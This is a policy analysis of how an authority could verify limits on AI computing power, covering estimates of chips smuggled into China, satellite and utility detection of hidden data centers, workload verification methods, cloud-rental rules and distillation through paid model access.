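The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling to China is the best available test of how many chips get past an authority that controls sales but does not track each chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. That global share is twice what is expected to go undetected under Plan A.

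Epoch estimated this number in two ways. The first started with public allegations of chips leaving legitimate channels, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each might sell, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000.

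The weakest input to Epoch's smuggling estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch assumed about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates of the number of smuggled chips are similar in size, but they are not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk used that number to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's method for its gray-market estimate.

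Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents, some of which may already be counted in the other estimates.

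The individual cases show where the controls failed. In the largest, prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. On paper, the servers had a legitimate foreign buyer. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in April and May of 2025. Some smaller cases have ended in admissions, such as a plea deal over the company Hao Global that covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

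The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is closer to what a register would reveal. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison exposed a gap of about 50,000 but did not show where the missing chips were, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

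Inspections have not always helped. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

A full register should do better than US enforcement has, because the government had no list of chip numbers to check and relied heavily on companies, informers and the press. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Investigators also tend to learn about smuggling late. Catching a repeat offender can improve the count by exposing years of earlier shipments, but 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in only a month.

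The smuggled chips are missing only from American records, so the Chinese government could declare them under a treaty, but it would have reason to keep them hidden if the United States were enforcing an AI monopoly.

### Chips outside the main supply chain

China makes some AI chips itself, and foreign suppliers' records do not cover the finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Within China, however, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply, including what its companies rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The 3 million between the low and high estimates is about ten times the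 303,000 that Plan A would leave untraced.

A treaty could put inspectors in Chinese factories, and MIRI's draft treaty would stop production at any plant inspectors could not monitor. Without access to the factories, a monopolist would have to estimate Chinese output from imports of machines and materials. Entirely secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory that could make frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide, although this could change if less advanced chips became enough to build dangerous AI.

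Older chips are harder to trace because many were sold before anyone kept count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia only from 2022, Google from 2023 and other makers from 2024. The missing chips would add little to the world total, most of which shipped in the last two years, but a hidden project could still use them. Older chips also lack the security features needed for reliable location checks, so inspectors would have to visit them or attach a second processor to report their location.

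Gaming chips are another gap. They are in ordinary homes and shops, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their scheme. Turning them into a training cluster is awkward, and MIRI's team thinks anyone buying and modifying them in large numbers would be easy to notice. But better methods for training over slow connections would make them more useful to a rival. A register that included them would have to record the property of many people who have no interest in building AI.

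### How fast the missing chips wear out

If the authority could track every new chip, the hidden stock would stop growing and then shrink as chips failed. If a fraction f of the remaining chips failed each year, a hidden stock of N chips would fall to N × (1 − f)^t after t years. After a decade, 303,000 chips would fall to about 181,000 at a yearly failure rate of 5 percent, or about 33,000 at 20 percent.

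MIRI's team knows of no good estimate of the real failure rate of AI chips. It probably depends on how the owner treats them, since chips that run hot all day should fail sooner than chips kept in storage. A patient rival could therefore store some as spares.

New leaks would keep the hidden stock of chips from reaching zero. If 10,000 chips leaked each year and a tenth of the hidden stock failed each year, the stock would settle at 100,000, where failures equal new leaks.

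Better algorithms could also outweigh the losses. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. A hidden project that lost a fifth of its chips each year but kept up with that progress could still do 4.8 times as much each year as the year before. Under a ban on AI research, the project might have to discover most of those improvements itself, which would probably slow its progress.

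## Searching for hidden computing sites

People searching for hidden sites look for signs of the power and cooling that even unregistered chips need. Ten thousand H100s and their servers draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and turn nearly all of it into heat. Supplying that power and removing the heat takes large equipment, many months of construction, and usually permits and staff.

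### What gives a data center away

Epoch AI maps large AI data centers by looking in satellite photographs for three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. The first is cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls. The second is backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows beside the building. The third is a substation that connects the site to the grid. In China, the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

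The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because it has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce. Epoch uses this formula:

power of the computers = heat each cooling unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the system's capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are rougher, but Epoch thinks four out of five come within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

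Power is only an approximate guide to computing capacity, because some chips do much more computation per watt. The estimates below are from Epoch AI's *Data Centers* and *Huawei Horinger*, both as of November 2026.

| Site | Power of the computers | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, Texas) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft, Georgia) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
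| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Tennessee) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Indiana) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger (Huawei, Inner Mongolia) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 8 megawatts at Abilene's efficiency, but about 21 with the Huawei chips at Horinger. A hidden project with smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore be harder to spot than an equally powerful one with Chinese chips. As chips become more efficient, the same project also fits into a smaller site.

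A data center is easiest to notice during construction. Most take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, even though each pixel is ten meters wide. Older images are archived, so analysts who become suspicious of a finished building can look back at its construction. Images taken before the roof went on may show from the foundations how many rows of racks the owner planned.

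Building a data center also leaves paperwork. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application may list their number and size, the address and the owner. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' records could also help, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips.

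### Which methods need consent

| Method | What it can show | What it needs from the watched country |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling plant, substations | Nothing |
| Thermal satellites | Whether a building is giving off heat | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same equipment in finer detail and from the side | Permission to fly |
| Utility records | Large, steady electricity use | The utility's cooperation |
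| Permits and sales records | Generators, building plans, equipment orders | Publication, or someone willing to share them |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Access to land near the site |
| Informants | Location, owner, purpose | No official consent, but people willing to talk |
| Intercepted communications | Traffic entering and leaving a site | Nothing |

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to FAS, so a single pass over all of China would cost at least $144 million. A large government could afford that, and several have their own satellites. Recognizing a data center in the images is harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can be used to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and think it may be difficult to distinguish either from other industrial buildings.

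Thermal images can show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips run constantly. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, that resolves details 3.5 meters across and shows the cooling systems and substations operating. But the owner is a bitcoin mining company, and heat alone can't show what the computers are calculating. Ordinary photographs sometimes also reveal activity. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists a building at Horinger as operational partly because colored streaks in an August 2026 image suggested that its cooling fans were turning.

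Utility records would reveal a large load that barely changes between day and night. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, but smelters, paper mills, cold-storage warehouses and bitcoin mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The records are most useful alongside satellite images, since a building that looks normal from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But a utility in an unwilling country would not hand over its records.

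Ground sensors can detect machinery even underground, but they have to be close to it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider them a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to search for one. They also expect intercepted communications to reveal little, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building.

Builders, technicians and suppliers may know what a site is for, which photographs cannot show. Smaller sites employ fewer people and so have fewer potential informants. Baker and colleagues propose combining satellite images and public information with inspections of suspect sites, but a monopolist without access to its rivals' buildings would have to do without the inspections.

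### From 10,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, the computers fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. They conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them.

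A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1 megawatt, and owners commonly use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment and also use power around the clock. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Neither its outward appearance nor its electricity use would distinguish it.

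The main evidence for drawing the line at 10 megawatts is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that searches satellite images for data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are invisible from orbit, since a program that finds a third of them would still miss four in a row about one time in five. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's equipment might reveal smaller sites. But a test sample can include only known data centers, so success on the large ones does not show how well the program would find a site its owner was hiding.

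Searching for smaller sites also means checking many more places. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that there were at most 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but at least 10,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A database from the market analysts 451 Research, updated to early 2026, lists more than 13,000 data centers of all sizes in 130 countries. None of these counts includes the ordinary buildings that a small hidden site would resemble. A 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States alone, so even a low rate of false alarms would lead investigators to thousands of innocent businesses.

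### How much have public searches found?

Epoch AI's map is the largest public test of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 percent of chips dates from the map's opening in November 2025, when it covered only 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. On December 3 Epoch put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide because the world total is also an estimate.

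Much of the unmapped compute is probably not secret. Epoch has concentrated on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing data centers at a tenth of that size, 10 megawatts. Even so, a small research group has found roughly half the world's AI compute using mostly public sources.

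But Epoch usually starts with a lead. Its analysts learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then look for them in satellite images. For example, they read in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana. They have also found new sites by chance, such as when they searched for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A rival that announced nothing would deprive them of most of these leads.

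Even large sites can be hard to assess. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but for now it is an exception to the rule that a site with 10,000 chips has conspicuous cooling. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told 404 Media that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts initially mistook one type of cooling unit for another and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. Owners also rent out computers under secret contracts, so analysts may know where a data center is but not who uses it.

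The FAS report compared satellite images with owners' public statements at two sites. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The earliest image, from May 2024, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which would have given an analyst who had not heard about the project no reason to suspect a data center.

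The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 AI chips. Images of its cooling equipment gave a power estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. In April 2025, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the company had permits for only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders detected this violation from the air, but they already knew the site's location and the permit limit.

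FAS concludes that satellite photographs work well for following construction at known sites but poorly for finding unknown data centers. Its report deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that even some of these may look too generic to recognize. That is more pessimistic than Clymer's perfect score for sites above 10 megawatts. Analysts could find more sites by using satellites to check places that chip records, suppliers or informants had already pointed to.

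### Data centers under the sea

Some writers on AI treaties worry that a state could put a data center where satellites cannot see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model on the seabed. Existing underwater data centers are far smaller. Microsoft's main test, off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, used a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers that drew 240 kilowatts. Less than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Only the Chinese company Highlander now operates underwater data centers commercially.

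The proposed cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules. Teague and colleagues think that existing undersea cables could supply the power and that seawater would make cooling easy. Repairs are the main obstacle. While Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted it 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable by hand, but today's capsules must be taken out of the water for repairs. Only a wealthy state could overcome this, at great cost and delay, and doing so would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

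Once running, an underwater cluster would be difficult to detect. Its heat would probably not warm the surface enough to stand out from natural variation, except in shallow, calm water. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear them, which would usually mean entering the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so confirming the source would probably take a sonar survey of the seabed.

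Construction would be much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires the same skills as building the capsules. Of the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. Satellites can track both the shipyards and the ships, but this helps only if tracking starts before the cluster is in place. Frequent repairs would probably give analysts more chances to notice it. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a much less likely hiding place than land, where sites are easier to build discreetly and to maintain.

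### When the owner hides the site

Most of the evidence on detectability comes from data centers whose owners had no particular reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think 100,000 would be difficult to hide and 10,000 considerably easier, but stress that researchers have barely studied concealment. Their only upper limit that seems firm is the number of chips unaccounted for. If that number is about a million, no hidden cluster can be much larger than a million chips.

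The forecasters behind Plan A have tried to model covert projects in more detail. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the result a best guess, with "substantial uncertainty", and notes that intuitions differ within the team. They think further work could improve the analysis considerably and find more ways to prevent or detect such projects.

The uncertainty is less serious for a monopolist that only wants to keep its lead. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest now uses over a gigawatt. To match that, a rival would have to hide a site a hundred times larger than the 10-megawatt line. Under a total ban, even a site at that line could be too much, since 10,000 H100s can perform more than 10^26 operations in a year.

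The chip register determines how long the search must continue. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the authority tracks every new chip into a monitored building, it has to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. A monopolist that could not monitor Chinese chip factories would have to keep searching, because those factories could supply chips to new hidden sites every year.

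### Training spread over many sites

The search described so far is for a project housed at a single site. Developers have good reason to use one site, because chips training the same model have to exchange updates constantly and connections are fastest within a building. If developers could train with slower connections, they could divide the work among many smaller sites.

A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, is 200 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending that much after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Researchers reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges and by compressing what the sites send. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to make distributed training use bandwidth about 100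 times more efficiently. A hundredfold saving would shorten the 27 minutes to 16 seconds.

DeepMind's result weakens the case for single vast data centers, but it does not show that a covert group could train a frontier model across dozens of small sites. The group would still have to coordinate the machines and handle failures at each site. If it succeeded, a project with 10,000 H100s could use ten sites that each looked like a supermarket from above, or a hundred the size of a shipping container. The search methods that work at 10 megawatts would then fail, even though the total computing power was the same.

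Spreading a project across many sites also gives investigators more chances to find it. If a project has 100 sites and investigators have a 5 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that they find at least one is over 99 percent. If the chance per site is only 0.1 percent, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 10 percent. Nobody knows which per-site figure is closer to the truth. Each site needs deliveries and maintenance, and updates that once stayed inside a building would have to travel between sites, where an intelligence agency might intercept them. Investigators who found one site could also use its suppliers, staff and network connections to trace the rest.

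Searching for buildings can do little to enforce the strictest limits. MIRI's draft treaty would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A set of 17 would break that limit but use about as much power as a dozen American homes, so the authority would have to rely on chip records and informants to find it.

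## Checking known computers and following data and model copies

A rival project could train its model in a building that the authority already knows about. The owner of a declared site with 100,000 H100s could report using all of them to answer customers' questions, while using 10,000 to train a model. The chip register would still be accurate, and the building would look the same from a satellite. In other cases, the owner might not even know about the training, because cloud companies rent chips to customers whose work they may not see.

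Inspectors at a declared site have to confirm that the jobs on the owner's list ran as described and that no large job is missing. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat will choose whichever check is easier to fool, so a strong check can't make up for a weak one. Their methods are for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and smaller jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error.

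### Accounting for chip time

The simplest check compares the hours that the chips were running with the hours that the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

Suppose a site ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner declares one licensed training run of 8 × 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, that run needs about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million could perform another 2.4 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. But the owner could say that its software reached only 31 percent of peak speed, which would account for every chip-hour.

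Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how efficiently the chips ran. Baker and colleagues report that chips run at anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. They suggest assuming high efficiency, so that an owner cannot hide a job by claiming the chips ran inefficiently, and giving technical help to honest owners who fall short. Owners could also pad the list by claiming the same job twice or adding calculations that do nothing, so inspectors have to examine the work itself.

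### Re-running samples of the work

During training, developers regularly save a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint. An inspector can pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the second checkpoint. If the checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 stretches and the owner has faked 5 percent of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95 percent of the time. Repeating 60 stretches of the run of 8 × 10^24 operations would take 1,000 H100s about two weeks.

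A clever cheat could join the records of separate training runs instead of inventing whole stretches. Only the joints would be false, and a random sample would probably miss them. The cheat could also submit code that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Researchers have proposed defenses, such as choosing the starting weights and the order of the data by a verifiably random process, and testing each checkpoint for memorization of the data just used to train it. Baker and colleagues note that tests of these defenses have been limited, and that nobody can rule out new tricks.

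Inspectors can check inference, the running of a finished model, by rerunning a sample of old questions on the declared model. This requires the owner to keep its customers' questions, which may include medical records or state secrets. Storing them would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them, so the obstacle is privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

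Mathematical proofs could replace some of this repetition. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They can confirm that a declared answer is genuine, but they can't reveal a hidden training run, because it produces no answers to check.

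### Measuring electricity and network traffic

Sensors outside a chip can show what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. A program learned the pattern of permitted work (inference or idling) from data that included no training. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

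One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip had such a monitor and the rate held, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might ignore any alarm that did not come from many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording from which the program learns, the monitor can miss hidden training later. The program also cannot tell a licensed training run from an illegal one, because it learned only to recognize work that is not training. It would therefore suit a monopolist that banned all training outside its own project better than a treaty that allowed some.

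Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, can give more detail. Analysts compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. This works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. Taps would work best on the links between individual chips, but those links are proprietary and are sometimes in the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware. Precise monitoring might require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean building and installing millions of them.

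### Cameras, inspectors and checks inside the chip

Data centers already have security cameras, and inspectors could add tamper-evident ones, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also check the building for hidden rooms during construction. Visits would also reveal power cables or generators that bypass the meters. These measures can show that the declared chips are present and that nobody has interfered with the sensors, but not what the chips are calculating.

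Checks inside the chip would reveal the most. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a record of the code and data in every job. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions would withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's related security technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

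In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a separate processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a protected enclosure and check or block the chip's work. If two blocs of countries did not trust each other's engineers, each could supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

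### Which methods work now?

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and visits | Whether the declared chips are present and untouched | Available now |
| Electricity meters | Roughly how many hours the chips ran | Ordinary meters available; tamper-proof ones need work |
| Current sensors on chips | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested in an experiment in 2026 |
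| Re-running samples | Whether declared jobs are genuine | Limited tests; needs secure computers |
| Network taps | What type of job is running, and some of its content | Months for simple devices, longer for links between chips |
| Checks inside chips | The code and data of every job | Some features exist; new ones would take several years |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Harack, Trager and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design and install. New features inside chips would take years to reach enough of the world's hardware. Interviews and protected channels for informants could start sooner than either, though their reliability is harder to judge.

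The field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on these methods in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* by the research group FAR.AI (2026). But the tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey by a self-described non-expert. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and using inspectors and satellites to confirm they are off. Better tools would allow the data centers to reopen for permitted work.

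Nearly all of these methods need the owner's cooperation. Harack and colleagues think spying and hacking are unlikely to give one government reliable, continuous knowledge of the computations in another's data centers. A monopolist could impose meters and taps at home and in allied countries, but it would have to rely on what it could learn from outside a rival power's sites.

### Inspectors who read the code, and sealed computers

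The most direct way to check a job is to let an expert read the code. The inspector can notice something odd, ask for another file and follow up a suspicion that nobody foresaw. But the inspector also learns the owner's trade secrets, and at a military site perhaps state secrets, so governments may refuse an agreement on those terms.

The alternative is a sealed computer that runs the checks and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant". Harack and colleagues describe how it could work:

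1. As each job runs, the owner's hardware calculates a short string of characters from the code, data and weights. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the files, but any change to them would produce a different string.
2. The inspectors receive the strings. The files stay with the owner.
3. Later, the owner sends the encrypted files to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
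4. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the files are the ones the owner actually used.
5. The computers run the inspectors' tests on the files, and only the verdict leaves the building.

In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and protect the computers so the owner cannot falsify the result. The owner controls what leaves the building, including any storage devices in people's pockets, so the inspectors cannot take the files. A thousand yes-or-no answers amount to at most 125 bytes, far too little to hold a model.

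The commitments have to cover everything the chips do, or the owner could leave out the illegal job. Security features in the chips or new network hardware would have to produce them. Some chips already have such a feature, called confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

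Sealed checks are also less flexible than a human reader, because a fixed test finds only the violations its writers anticipated. A rival that had invented a new training method might pass. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor could work inside the sealed center, devise new tests as it went, and have its memory wiped afterward. They are unsure when such auditors will be reliable enough.

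A treaty gives both sides reason to pay for the sealed version, since each has secrets to protect from the other. A monopolist inspecting everyone else would have less reason to do so. Reading the code would let it find violations that no test covers, and let it take any good ideas. Owners would know this, so those with the best ideas would have the strongest motive to hide them.

### Audited compute disclosures

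A less ambitious approach relies on company records and an outside auditor. Under the scheme Dean and Larsen published for the AI Futures Project in November 2026, each company would log its chip use and the account behind every job. For experiments, it would also log the code and datasets. For customers' requests, it would log the model, the amount of text, and the conversation itself unless the customer had an agreement against that.

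AI programs and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not helping. An outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, partly so that chief executives will investigate their own companies.

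Their estimate of a 6 percent error assumes auditing measures beyond this basic version, which companies could cheat. Two of the tricks that worry them most are doing work on computers outside the scheme and classifying research that improves a company's models as something else, neither of which requires an outright lie. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail".

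An error of 6 percent would be acceptable for their purpose. They want companies to cut the share of compute used to make models more capable, from 66 percent to 20 percent in their example, and an auditor could see a change of that size. The same error would be far too large under a ban, because at a company with a million H100-equivalents it amounts to 60,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

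The audit also has to reach beyond the company's own computers. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must confirm that the computers they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. A company might also use another developer's publicly available model for its research, and the other developer's log would then show that work as ordinary service to a customer.

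### Customers who rent chips

Anyone with a credit card can rent some computing power, and a rival with more money can rent thousands of chips. To detect this, the authority needs cloud companies to find out who their customers are, who ultimately owns those customers, and which accounts the same people control.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses part of the problem. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presents it as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or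 another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries also count. Data centers that already provide that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. That many could perform 10^24 operations in under six weeks and nearly 10^25 in a year.

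The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and share work. A customer could therefore try renting 700 chips from each of 15 unconnected providers, for a total of more than 10,000. Training one model across them would be difficult, but the customer could still run separate experiments. No provider would see all the rentals unless they all reported their customers to a common register.

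The rule also depends on what the seller knows, and customers can lie. A front company like the one in the Supermicro case could rent chips as well as buy them. Baker and colleagues would exempt small users from some checks but investigate a sample of them to confirm that they are small. A monopolist would have to go further than the American rule, which selects customers by where they are based, because a rival project in a friendly country would also be a violation.

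### Distillation through paid access

A rival can also acquire abilities through distillation, without getting a stronger model's weights or doing all the research. It asks the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This still takes chips, but far fewer than the original developer used.

Each question looks like ordinary paid use, so the company selling access has to look for patterns. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without copying anything. Anthropic said it looks for accounts that act together and for prompts designed to make the model write out its reasoning so another model can learn from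 it.

Account records can show that thousands of customers share a payment method or send requests on the same schedule. But someone usually has to read the questions to tell a distiller from a large business with many employees. Companies promise some customers not to keep their conversations, and Dean and Larsen's logs would leave those conversations out. A distiller with such an agreement would be much harder to identify.

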